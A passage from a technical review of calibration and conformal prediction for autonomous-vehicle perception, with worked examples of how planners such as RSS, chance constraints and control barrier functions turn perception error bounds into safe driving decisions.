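| Simulated fog | Not reported | 8.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Simulated snow | Not reported | 10.7% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Average of five alterations | 13.0% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

In darkness, the calibration error after isotonic regression is nearly three times what it is on the original recordings. On average, isotonic regression cuts the error from 13.0% to 7.4% for the camera and from 22.5% to 7.1% for LiDAR. These figures, from Beemelmanns and colleagues, are more favourable than their statement that rescaling under altered conditions ends up close to the uncalibrated model. The feature check helps most in darkness and in Singapore, but it makes calibration worse in fog for both sensors and in snow for LiDAR.

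The corrected scores also give little information about where an object is. On the original recordings, isotonic regression reduced PETR's LaECE only from 27.2% to 22.9%, probably because it is fitted to labels that mark each box simply as right or wrong.

To check the predicted position variances, Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the share of true positions that should fall inside an interval with the share that did, and averaged the gap over all interval sizes. Temperature scaling reduced the gap from 4.4 to 1.7 percentage points on the original recordings. After scaling, the gap was 3.8 points on the altered recordings and 8.6 in Singapore. The new city therefore increased the gap more than the simulated weather did, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe geometry as relatively stable between places. Part of the increase may come from training on Boston alone, which leaves less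 data. All these figures exclude boxes more than 2 m from a real object, so they leave out the largest position errors.

Taylor and colleagues report a similar pattern from Kuzucu and colleagues' tests on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog. Isotonic regression reduced location-aware calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the detector's bounding boxes were still less accurate in fog.

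### Do ensembles beat rescaling?

Rescaling assigns the same probability to any two boxes with the same class and score, even if one shows a pedestrian in sunshine and the other a shape in fog. Ensembles and dropout sampling should be able to distinguish these cases, which is the main argument for the extra computation they require.

Beemelmanns and colleagues found that ensembling did not improve calibration. An ensemble of six networks had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of 9.1% with cameras and 16.0% with LiDAR, slightly worse than a single uncorrected network (8.6% and 15.5%). Dropout sampling did slightly worse than the ensemble. Isotonic regression reduced the single network's error to 3.0% and 1.9%. The ensemble also lowered the camera detector's average precision from 38.3% to 33.2%, partly because the step that merges boxes from different networks tends to combine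 neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Doubling the ensemble to 12 networks brought no overall improvement.

In an occupancy network, every cube has a fixed position, so there are no boxes to merge. Heidrich and colleagues found that an ensemble did help with this kind of network. The table shows the ECE they measured on nuScenes and on versions of it with simulated fog, snow and other faults.

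| Model | Original, no correction | Original, temperature scaling | Altered, no correction | Altered, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.8% | 2.8% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Five networks | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

A rescaled single network beats an uncorrected ensemble, but when both are rescaled, the ensemble's error is more than 40% lower. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared uncorrected ensembles with rescaled single networks, so their results don't show whether a rescaled ensemble of detectors would do better. The occupancy percentages may also make every model look better than it is, because many of the grid's 640,000 cubes are probably easy to recognise as empty air.

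A single network may provide much of the ensemble's advantage in less time. When Heidrich and colleagues adjusted the temperature for each scene according to how unusual its features were, a single network reached 2.0% on the original recordings and 1.7% on the altered ones. With a similar adjustment, the ensemble reached 1.5% and 1.7% but took almost five times as long per frame.

Researchers have also tried to improve calibration during training by penalizing miscalibrated scores. *Beyond Classification* (2023) says this handles changed conditions better than rescaling, and *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports lower errors than rescaling on Foggy Cityscapes and BDD100K. Kuzucu and colleagues object that such comparisons fitted the rescaling to images from a different dataset and did not train the ordinary detector for long enough. When they trained both detectors longer and on larger images, the ordinary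 detector's D-ECE on Cityscapes was 2.9% and Cal-DETR's was 4.0%. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests, the Cal-DETR method made almost no difference to the LiDAR detector and slightly worsened the camera detector's calibration.

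## Conformal prediction for object detection

Conformal prediction uses a detector's errors on held-out examples to compute a margin around a new prediction that is guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Recalibration brings the detector's probabilities and variances closer to its actual errors but gives no such guarantee. The conformal guarantee holds for any detector and any distribution of errors, as long as the held-out errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

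### From ranked errors to a margin

Suppose engineers want an error margin for a detector's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian. In split conformal prediction, the most common form of conformal prediction, they take 999 labelled pedestrians not used in training and record the size of the detector's error on each. On the road, the detector then estimates the distance to a new pedestrian, with an unknown error.

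If her error and the 999 calibration errors are exchangeable, hers is equally likely to take any rank when all 1,000 are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration error. That calibration error is the margin. If it is 1.8 m and the detector reports 40 m, the interval runs from 38.2 to 41.8 m.

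In general, with n calibration errors and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The same argument works for any measure of error, including the distance between a predicted path and the real one.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over pedestrians. One set of 999 errors may contain unusually small ones, and its margin will then be too narrow for as long as the car uses it. If the examples are independent, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Nearly half of all sets give slightly less than 90%, and about 2% give less than 88%. With only 99 errors, the standard deviation is 3 points. Engineers can allow for an unlucky set by choosing a higher rank. If they use the 925th smallest of 999 errors, the chance that true coverage is below 90% is under 1%.

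### Margins around a box

A box in an image has four edges, and each needs its own margin. The chance that at least one true edge falls outside its margin is at most the sum of the chances for each edge, so margins with 90% coverage per edge guarantee only 60% coverage for the whole box. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted miss rate by four. For a 90% guarantee on the box, each edge may miss in 2.5% of cases, so with 999 calibration errors per edge, the margin is the 975th smallest error. The correction is valid however the four edges' errors are related, but it makes the box larger than necessary if large errors tend to occur together.

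A fixed margin enlarges small boxes proportionally more than large ones. A margin of 12 pixels on each side would make a distant pedestrian's 12.5-pixel-wide box almost three times as wide, but would hardly matter for a lorry just ahead. Scaled margins avoid this by dividing each calibration error by the standard deviation σ that the network predicted for it, then ranking the ratios. If the chosen ratio is 2.5, an edge with a σ of 2 pixels gets a margin of 5 pixels, and an edge with a σ of 8 pixels gets a margin of 20. The guarantee holds even if σ is a poor estimate, because the ratios are still exchangeable, but the wide margins will then be in the wrong places.

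Ries and colleagues compared fixed and scaled margins using EfficientDet, a detector they trained to predict variances. They trained one version on KITTI and another on BDD100K, and also tested the second on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. For each dataset, they averaged results over 100 random splits, with 80% of the boxes for calibration and 20% for testing. A true box counts as covered if the enlarged predicted box completely contains it. The IoU in the table is between the enlarged and true boxes.

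| Dataset | Predicted boxes | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled | Reduction in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 18.4% |
| BDD100K | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 8.2% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% | 11.1% |

The interval score is an interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. With α = 0.1, an interval 24 pixels wide that misses by 3 pixels scores 24 + 20 × 3 = 84.

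The coverage figures look low because the margins were set at 90% per edge, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box. Scaling lowered coverage by two or three points on every dataset, so some of the improvement in IoU may come from boxes that contain the object less often. Ries and colleagues conclude that scaling does not sacrifice coverage, which is true only in the sense that every figure stays above 60%. In another of their tests on KITTI, with margins set at 95% per edge, both methods covered 88% of boxes, but the IoU was 70.2% with scaled margins and 59.0% with fixed ones, so scaling helps even at equal coverage. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would need margins set at 97.5% per edge, which would make the boxes larger than in either test.

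### Sets of classes, and declining to answer

For classification, the error can be 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true class. If the 900th smallest of 999 such errors is 0.7, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A detection with probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "car" then gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and a planner can allow for how either might move.

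Class sets also help with box margins. Engineers may want a separate margin for each class, but the car does not know the true class. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes the class set first and then uses the widest margin of any class in it. The 88% result on KITTI comes from this two-step method. Ries and colleagues built the class sets by adding classes in order of probability until the total reached a calibrated threshold. A penalty for large sets reduced the average size from 3.46 classes to 1.77.

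They set the class step to miss in 1% of cases and the box step in 20%, and multiplied 0.99 by 0.80 to get a joint guarantee of 79.2%. This assumes that success in one step does not make success in the other less likely. Subtracting both miss rates from 100% gives a guarantee of 79% without that assumption, so there is little reason to rely on it.

A system can signal uncertainty by returning a large set of classes or by declining to answer. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi et al., 2025) combines a conformal threshold for the class set with a second threshold for abstention. It chooses the second threshold to maximise the share of unreliable predictions rejected minus the share of reliable ones rejected. A threshold that rejected 80% of unreliable predictions and 15% of reliable ones would score 0.65.

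They tested this on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and the 3D shape dataset ModelNet40, with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. The target coverage was 90%. On ImageNet, coverage stayed between 90.0% and 91.1% in fog, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as motion blur increased. The CIFAR-100 prediction sets grew from 1.9 to 6.8 classes on average, which was not enough to keep coverage at the target. Abstention rose from 27% to 58% under the same blur. On ImageNet, the system abstained on about half of the images even under mild disturbance.

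A car that declines to classify an obstacle must still respond to it, such as by slowing down, so abstaining this often would be impractical. Abstaining also weakens the guarantee. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets omit the true class, which is 90% coverage. If the system abstains on 500 images and only 30 of those omissions are among them, the other 70 are in the 500 images it keeps, where coverage is 86%. The published abstention rule also does not specify which label's probability to compare with the threshold on a new image. A car does not know the true label, so it could use only the predicted one.

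### Limiting the share of missed objects

Engineers can measure a box's error only after matching the box to a real object, so box margins usually do not account for objects the detector missed. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, the boxes contain only 72% of all pedestrians.

Conformal risk control addresses this by calibrating the detector's score threshold. Each calibration image gets a loss between 0 and 1, the share of its objects that the detector misses at a given threshold. Engineers then choose the highest threshold for which

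(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss for the new image, which occurs if the detector misses every object. With 999 images and a budget of 20%, the losses may add up to at most 199, an average of 19.9%. The proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss, which is true of missed objects because a lower threshold only adds boxes.

Taylor and colleagues used this method with YOLOv8x on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, sand and snow. They allowed a miss rate of up to 20%. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. Using a separate threshold for each type of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. At night on BDD100K, the same approach produced so many false boxes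 that the guarantee would probably be useless to a planner.

Lowering the score threshold cannot recover every missed object. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so this detector cannot meet a miss budget below that share. Reducing the share requires a better detector or another sensor.

Taylor and colleagues also propose choosing how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss, instead of choosing the miss rate. Expected loss is then lowest if the detector keeps every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, but in fog 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, rather than about 9%. The rule has no guarantee on the miss rate yet, although they plan to add one with conformal risk control.

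*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the score threshold first, then the box margins and class sets. In the paper's main tests, the threshold step only counts boxes, so three boxes around parked cars give a loss of zero in an image that shows three pedestrians. The next step assigns each real object to its nearest box and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. A box around a parked car may therefore have to stretch to reach a missed pedestrian.

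Taylor and colleagues repeated these tests on COCO photographs and found much smaller margins. In one configuration, the stretch, which compares the area of the enlarged boxes with that of the original boxes, was 1.24 instead of the published 4.54. The difference probably comes from a bug that misplaces YOLO's boxes when the software processes several images at once. The published miss rate was still within its 5% limit because calibration had compensated for the misplaced boxes with large margins. Good coverage is therefore weak evidence that a detector works properly, and engineers should also check the size of the margins.

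### When the average hides distant pedestrians

Coverage can vary with distance as well as between day and night. If a distance margin covers 846 of 900 nearby pedestrians and 54 of 100 distant ones, overall coverage is 90%, but nearly half of the distant pedestrians are outside their intervals. This could easily happen with a fixed margin in metres, since distance errors usually grow with range.

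Learned margins can shift coverage between groups too. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict a margin from features such as a box's size, position and score. With one detector on BDD100K, the average interval for an edge shrank from 59.8 to 28.8 pixels. Coverage was 89.6% overall, but 94.2% for objects that look small in the image and 84.7% for large ones. This was partly deliberate, as the training target was 90% for small objects and 85% for large ones. For driving, higher coverage for large objects might be safer, because objects that fill much of the image are often the closest.

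The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. With 999 errors in each distance band, every band gets its own 90% guarantee, as long as the car assigns pedestrians to bands by a quantity it can measure, such as the predicted distance. But three classes, four distance bands and four kinds of weather make 48 groups, which would need about 48,000 labelled objects, and rare groups are the hardest to fill. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class, which they did not have for every class. Separate margins for each class reduced their interval score on KITTI by 8.4% with scaling and 2.7% without it.

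Automatically grouping similar cases needs less data but does not fully solve the problem. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) improves per-class coverage overall on CIFAR-100, but coverage for a few classes remains well below 90%. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions.

An average can also exclude the difficult cases. The detection experiment in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) leaves out objects that cover less than 0.1% of the image. In a 1280 by 720 image with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide falls below that size beyond about 30 m, so a guarantee calibrated this way would not apply to her at those distances.

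### Video frames and new cities

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive. At ten frames a second, 999 frames cover about 100 seconds and may show the same few pedestrians, so they contain far less information than 999 separate encounters. Splitting such frames at random between calibration and testing hides the problem, because both halves contain nearly identical images. Taylor and colleagues therefore keep near-duplicates in the same half.

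A stronger remedy is to treat each recording as one case. Engineers take the largest error from each of 999 recordings of similar length and use the 900th smallest of these errors as the margin. In 90% of new recordings, every error stays within the margin. This margin is larger, but the guarantee covers a whole recording instead of one frame.

A new city or a change in the weather also breaks exchangeability. The CODA results do not measure this effect, although Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test of changed conditions. The scenes were new to the detector, but the random splits apparently took the calibration and test boxes from the same collection, so the guarantee should hold. To test the margins under changed conditions, engineers would have to calibrate them on BDD100K and apply them unchanged to CODA.

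If the car can detect what has changed, calibrating separately for each condition restores the guarantee. But recognising the condition can be difficult. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. Another option is to weight the calibration examples. If rain makes up 5% of the calibration set but half of the current driving, each rainy example gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each dry one a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The weighted errors represent the new mix, but 999 of them carry only about as much information as 190 unweighted ones. The weights correct only for how often it rains. If rain in the new city is heavier, the guarantee may still fail by an amount that engineers cannot compute without new labels.

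### One miss in 10,000

A 90% guarantee is far too weak for avoiding collisions, but a much stronger one requires far more data. With 999 calibration errors and an accepted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula asks for the 1,000th smallest error. There are only 999, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1,

which is 9,999 errors for this miss rate. The theorem that Andéol and colleagues use for risk control has the same minimum when the largest possible loss is 1.

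With exactly 9,999 errors, the margin equals the largest one, so a single wrong label could determine it. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, and about 37% of them give a true miss rate above 1 in 10,000. To be 99.9% confident that the rate is lower, engineers need about 69,000 independent errors, again using the largest as the margin.

The Bonferroni correction allows each of a box's four edges a miss rate of 1 in 40,000, which raises the minimum calibration set to 39,999 boxes. Engineers can avoid this by ranking only the largest of the four scaled errors in each box, which lowers the minimum back to 9,999. Calibrating 48 groups separately would still take about 480,000 objects, which a fleet can record but somebody must label accurately.

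Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is a modest guarantee for a system that runs continuously. At ten outputs a second, a car following another vehicle for an hour receives 36,000 position estimates, and on average 3.6 of them would fall outside their margins.

### Prediction sets for attacked images

An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability by altering the new image, while the calibration images are clean. Adversarially robust conformal methods widen the ordinary prediction set by the largest effect that any change in a stated perturbation set can have. Randomized smoothing can bound this effect.

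For a box edge, engineers first calibrate the smoothed detector on clean images. Suppose the resulting 90% margin is 12 pixels and the median edge in the camera image is at pixel 640, which gives an ordinary interval from 628 to 652. In the earlier median smoothing example, a perturbation of size σ could move this edge only as far as pixel 636 or pixel 645. The clean image's median edge must therefore lie between those values, and the true edge is within 12 pixels of it in 90% of cases. The robust interval runs from 624 to 657, which is 33 pixels wide instead of 24.

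Class sets widen in a similar way. Take the earlier rule that includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3, now with probabilities averaged over noisy copies in both calibration and use. The smoothing theorem limits how far a perturbation of size ε can shift these averages, and the robust rule lowers the cut-off to

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7) + ε/σ).

For ε = σ = 0.25, the cut-off falls from 0.30 to 0.064. This adds "car", which has a probability of 0.10, to the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. In practice the sets must be slightly larger than this, because the vehicle can only estimate the averages from a limited number of noisy copies.

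The guarantee again covers only small changes. Even a shift of one grey level in every pixel of a 1280 by 720 image is 26 times this σ. Protecting against it would lower the cut-off almost to zero, so the set would include nearly every class the detector can predict.

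## How a planner turns an error bound into a driving decision

The simplest way to use a bound on a distance error is to plan for the shortest distance it allows. To stop, a car with speed v, reaction time ρ and braking rate a needs a distance of

vρ + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while braking, a total of 26.25 m.

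Suppose perception reports a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead. If the error is at most 3 m, the obstacle is at least 27 m away and the car can keep its speed. If the error could be 5 m, the obstacle may be only 25 m away. The highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance d is

v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad),

which is 14.6 m/s for d = 25 m. The wider bound costs only 0.4 m/s, as long as the car slows down in time. If it is still doing 15 m/s when the obstacle first appears, it may hit the obstacle at 3.9 m/s.

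Worst-case planning applies the same idea in every direction. The planner enlarges each obstacle by its error bound and keeps the path outside the enlarged shape. For stopping, only overestimates of the distance are dangerous, so engineers can count underestimates as zero error when they calibrate the margin. This usually makes the margin smaller.

The planner also needs a bound on the braking rate. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 15 m/s is 45 m, so that speed is unsafe with an obstacle 30 m ahead, even if the distance is measured perfectly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* points out that allowing for the worst physical conditions can severely restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety.

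In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) group situations by camera view, speed and control command, and compute a separate conformal margin for the vehicle's next state in each group. A car could then use a wider margin on an icy road it has never driven on, if the calibration data include similar ice. They have tested the method only in simulation.

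### Safe distances in moving traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) extends the stopping calculation to a car that follows another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They assume that the rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during its reaction time and then brakes at a_min or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than a_max. The safe distance is then

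d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρa_accel)²/(2a_min) − v_f²/(2a_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.

With no acceleration and a stationary obstacle, the formula gives the same 26.25 m as before. If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the reaction time, the distance rises to 29.1 m, which leaves only 0.9 m of the 30 m gap for perception error.

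Errors in the front car's estimated speed also affect the safe distance. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 12.2 m. If the front car is actually travelling at 12 m/s, the safe distance is 17.3 m, about 5 m more. A cautious planner should therefore use the lowest front-car speed within the error bound.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions about braking hold and the reported distances and speeds are right. They also show that the size of a position error can be a poor guide to its danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a vehicle has stopped 150 m ahead. A sideways error of 5 m is about 3% of that distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be at the roadside or in the car's lane. If the vehicle appears to be in the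 lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. They propose measuring sideways errors in lane widths instead.

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends RSS to uncertain perception. As Hoss and colleagues summarise it, PURSS compares the actions the RSS rules allow in the scene perception reports with those they allow in the true scene. An action allowed only in the reported scene is a potential safety risk.

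Suppose the obstacle is 25 m away and the car can safely drive at up to 14.6 m/s. If perception reports 30 m, the planner would allow up to 16.2 m/s, so it could choose an unsafe speed above 14.6 m/s. If perception reports 20 m, the planner would allow only 12.8 m/s, and the car would drive more slowly than it needs to. A planner can avoid the unsafe speeds by allowing only actions that are safe for every scene within the error bound.

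An earlier method by Salay and colleagues also measures how much harm an error could cause, by comparing the worst-case severity of the actions chosen using the tested perception system with that of the actions chosen using a reference system. If a car brakes at 6 m/s², timed to stop just before an obstacle's reported position, and the obstacle is actually 5 m closer, the car hits it at √(2 × 6 × 5) = 7.7 m/s. Hoss and colleagues note that Salay's case study covers only classification errors, not missed objects or position errors.

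*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, mentions that such a planner could also use the network's confidence scores and disagreements between different types of sensor data.

### Accepting a stated risk

Some error distributions have no useful upper limit. A chance constraint instead caps the probability of an unsafe outcome, such as the obstacle being closer than the stopping distance. If the distance error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, the planner needs a margin of

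−σΦ⁻¹(δ)

to keep the risk at δ, where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse function as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 2 m and a risk of 0.1%, the margin is 3.09 × 2 = 6.2 m. The planner treats the obstacle reported at 30 m as if it were at 23.8 m, which limits the car to 14.2 m/s.

This depends heavily on the stated σ. If the true standard deviation is 4 m, a 6.2 m margin is only 1.55 standard deviations and the risk is about 6%, some 60 times the chosen limit of 0.1%. Staying within that limit would require a 12.4 m margin and a speed of at most 11.9 m/s. Even if σ is 2 m, a detector that overestimates distances by 1 m on average raises the risk to about 0.5%.

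The normal distribution is an assumption too. If engineers know only the mean and the standard deviation, the best general bound (Cantelli's inequality) requires a margin of 31.6σ for a 0.1% risk. For σ = 2 m, that is 63 m, more than twice the distance to the obstacle. The reduction from 63 m to 6.2 m comes almost entirely from assuming that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. A calibration test with a few hundred objects provides little evidence about errors that should occur once in a thousand cases.

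*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart et al., 2022) combines this approach with RSS. The planner chooses a safety distance so that the probability that the true traffic state requires a larger one stays below a threshold. This covers uncertainty in speed as well as position, since both affect the RSS distance.

### Barrier functions with measurement error

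A planner usually produces a path several times a second, but the controller must choose a braking or steering command at every moment. A control barrier function can supply a safety rule for those commands. It is a number h, computed from the vehicle's state, that is positive or zero whenever the state is safe. The controller may let h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

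In the simplest version, α is a positive constant. Because h cannot fall any further once it reaches zero, a car that starts in a safe state stays safe.

For the obstacle ahead, let h be the distance that would remain after a full stop, d − 0.5v − v²/12. At 30 m and 15 m/s, h is 3.75 m. With α = 4 per second, h may fall at up to 15 m/s, which is how fast it falls if the car holds its speed. The car may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate.

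Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term for errors in the estimated state. If the error is at most ε, the control input u must satisfy

F + Gu − ε(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh.

Here F is the rate at which h would change without any control input, and Gu is the input's effect on that rate, both computed from the estimated state. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ are upper bounds on how quickly F, αh and G can change as the state changes. The last term grows with the input because an error in the estimated state can also cause an error in the predicted effect of the brakes.

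If only the distance is uncertain, K₁ and K₃ are zero in this example and K₂ is 4. A 3 m error bound then requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or harder immediately, even though the stopping calculation would let it hold its speed for another 0.75 m. A 5 m bound requires 6.7 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the car should have slowed down earlier. The definition puts no limit on the input, so engineers must check separately that the brakes are strong enough.

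The theorem holds only if engineers know a valid error bound ε for every measurement the sensors can produce in the safe set. A conformal margin with 99.9% coverage does not meet this condition, because one error in a thousand may exceed the margin. The theorem also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. This assumption fails when a van could be hiding a pedestrian, because the camera image is the same whether or not she is there.

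Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. They note that controllers often include a slack term, which lets them break the safety rule, at a large penalty, when no input satisfies it. The car still receives a command in that case, but the safety proof no longer applies.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the controller and calculate how accurate perception must be. A perception contract gives the largest perception error in each state that still leaves the controller provably safe. The table shows a simple contract for an obstacle reported at 30 m.

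| Speed | Stopping distance | Largest allowed overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 25.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 16.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 26.25 m | 3.75 m |

A single accuracy requirement for all speeds would have to be 3.75 m, which is far stricter than a slow car needs. With the contract, engineers can instead judge each error by the state in which it occurs, dividing every overestimate in a labelled test set by the contract's limit for that state and counting the ratios above 1. As in the earlier sampling calculation, 6,905 independent encounters without a violation would give 99.9% confidence that fewer than one such encounter in 1,000 violates the contract.

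*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) takes a closely related approach. Developers first design and analyse a controller as if perception were exact. The method then adds a stated perception error to the model so that they can make the controller safe despite that error. In a case study, the method also finds the largest error the design can tolerate.

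Proving that a camera network meets such a limit is much harder than calculating the limit. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), it is still an open question how to build a model of camera perception that is provably at least as pessimistic as reality. Error rates are uncertain even when estimated from a large test set. The models used for verification also divide the world into a limited number of states, whereas real distances and lighting vary continuously.

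### Margins around predicted paths

A planner needs a margin around a moving obstacle at each future time step. A 2023 method by Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues gets these margins from conformal prediction. Engineers run a trajectory predictor on recorded paths and measure the distance between the predicted and true positions at each time step. Conformal prediction uses these errors to calculate a radius for each time step, and the planner must keep the car outside a circle of that radius around the obstacle's predicted position.

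If a plan covers H steps and may fail with probability δ, the method allows each step a miss rate of δ/H. This is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to time steps instead of box edges.

The car in the example takes 3 s to stop, or 30 steps of 0.1 s. Dividing a total risk of 0.1% equally among the steps allows each a risk of 1 in 30,000. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 2 m at every step, the margin would grow from 6.2 to 8.0 m and the speed limit would fall from 14.2 to 13.5 m/s. If engineers don't assume normal errors, they need at least 29,999 recorded paths to get a finite radius. They can reduce this to 999 by ranking only the largest scaled error on each path, as with the four edges of a box.

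*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) adapts the method to limited computing time. The planner estimates each obstacle's collision risk and uses an accurate but slow predictor for the riskiest ones. For the rest, it uses a faster, less accurate predictor, which needs larger circles. If time runs out, the planner ignores the obstacles with the lowest estimated risk.

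The test used a simulated wheeled robot among 40 moving obstacles, with a horizon of 30 steps and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The table shows results for three of the seven time limits tested, with 500 runs at each limit. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal without a collision. The number of steps is an average over successful runs only.

| Time for predictions | Success, mixed | Success, slow only | Success, fast only | Steps, mixed | Steps, slow only | Steps, fast only |
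|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 93.0% | 71.0% | 93.8% | 167.3 | 119.7 | 193.2 |
| 45 ms | 96.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 173.5 | 164.2 | 192.7 |
| 60 ms | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 174.5 | 169.9 | 194.9 |

At 60 ms, the fast predictor's larger circles make journeys about 15% longer than with the slow predictor. At 30 ms, the slow predictor has the shortest average journey, mostly because its difficult runs fail and are left out of the average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the mixture gives the best balance, which is reasonable for the tighter limits. At 60 ms, however, the slow predictor alone did slightly better than the mixture on both measures. With 500 runs, differences of one or two percentage points in success could be due to chance.

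The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot, but a pedestrian may step out because she sees a car slowing down. It also excludes obstacles that the planner ignores. The radii come from all recorded paths, but the planner chooses a predictor for each obstacle according to risk, so either predictor may be less accurate on the obstacles it receives than on the full set. Without further assumptions, the miss rate for each obstacle could be up to twice the stated rate, because either predictor could miss.

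### When the margins block the road

A guarantee is useless if the car can satisfy it only by stopping. Yang and colleagues found that the fast predictor's large circles sometimes left their robot with no feasible plan, even when it had enough computing time. RSS has the same problem with extreme settings. If a planner assumes that the car ahead might brake infinitely hard, it must treat every car as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption.

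An error in an obstacle's estimated position along the road usually only makes the car slow down, but a sideways error can leave the planner with no room to pass. Suppose two rows of parked cars leave a gap of 3.5 m, and each row's sideways position is uncertain by 1 m. After the planner enlarges both rows by that amount, the gap is 1.5 m, which is too narrow for a car 1.9 m wide at any speed.

Getting closer often widens the gap that the planner can count on, because position errors tend to be smaller at shorter distances. If the error is 5% of the distance, it falls from 1 m at 20 m to 0.5 m at 10 m, and the gap grows to 2.5 m. The planner therefore does not have to decide at 20 m whether the car will fit, and can continue towards the gap as long as the car can still stop in front of it.

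Separate margins for different conditions also help, because a margin calibrated on all weather is wider than necessary on a clear day. If the margin still rules out the gap, somebody has to decide whether to accept more risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values for the braking assumptions in RSS, since those values determine what every driver may expect of others.

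A planner also needs a fallback for when no plan meets the constraints. The obvious one is to brake hard, which can be dangerous at high speed with another car close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car whose sensors work poorly in fog would already be driving slowly, so an emergency stop would do less harm. This works only if the system recognises the poor conditions before it needs to stop.

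### Objects that never reach the list

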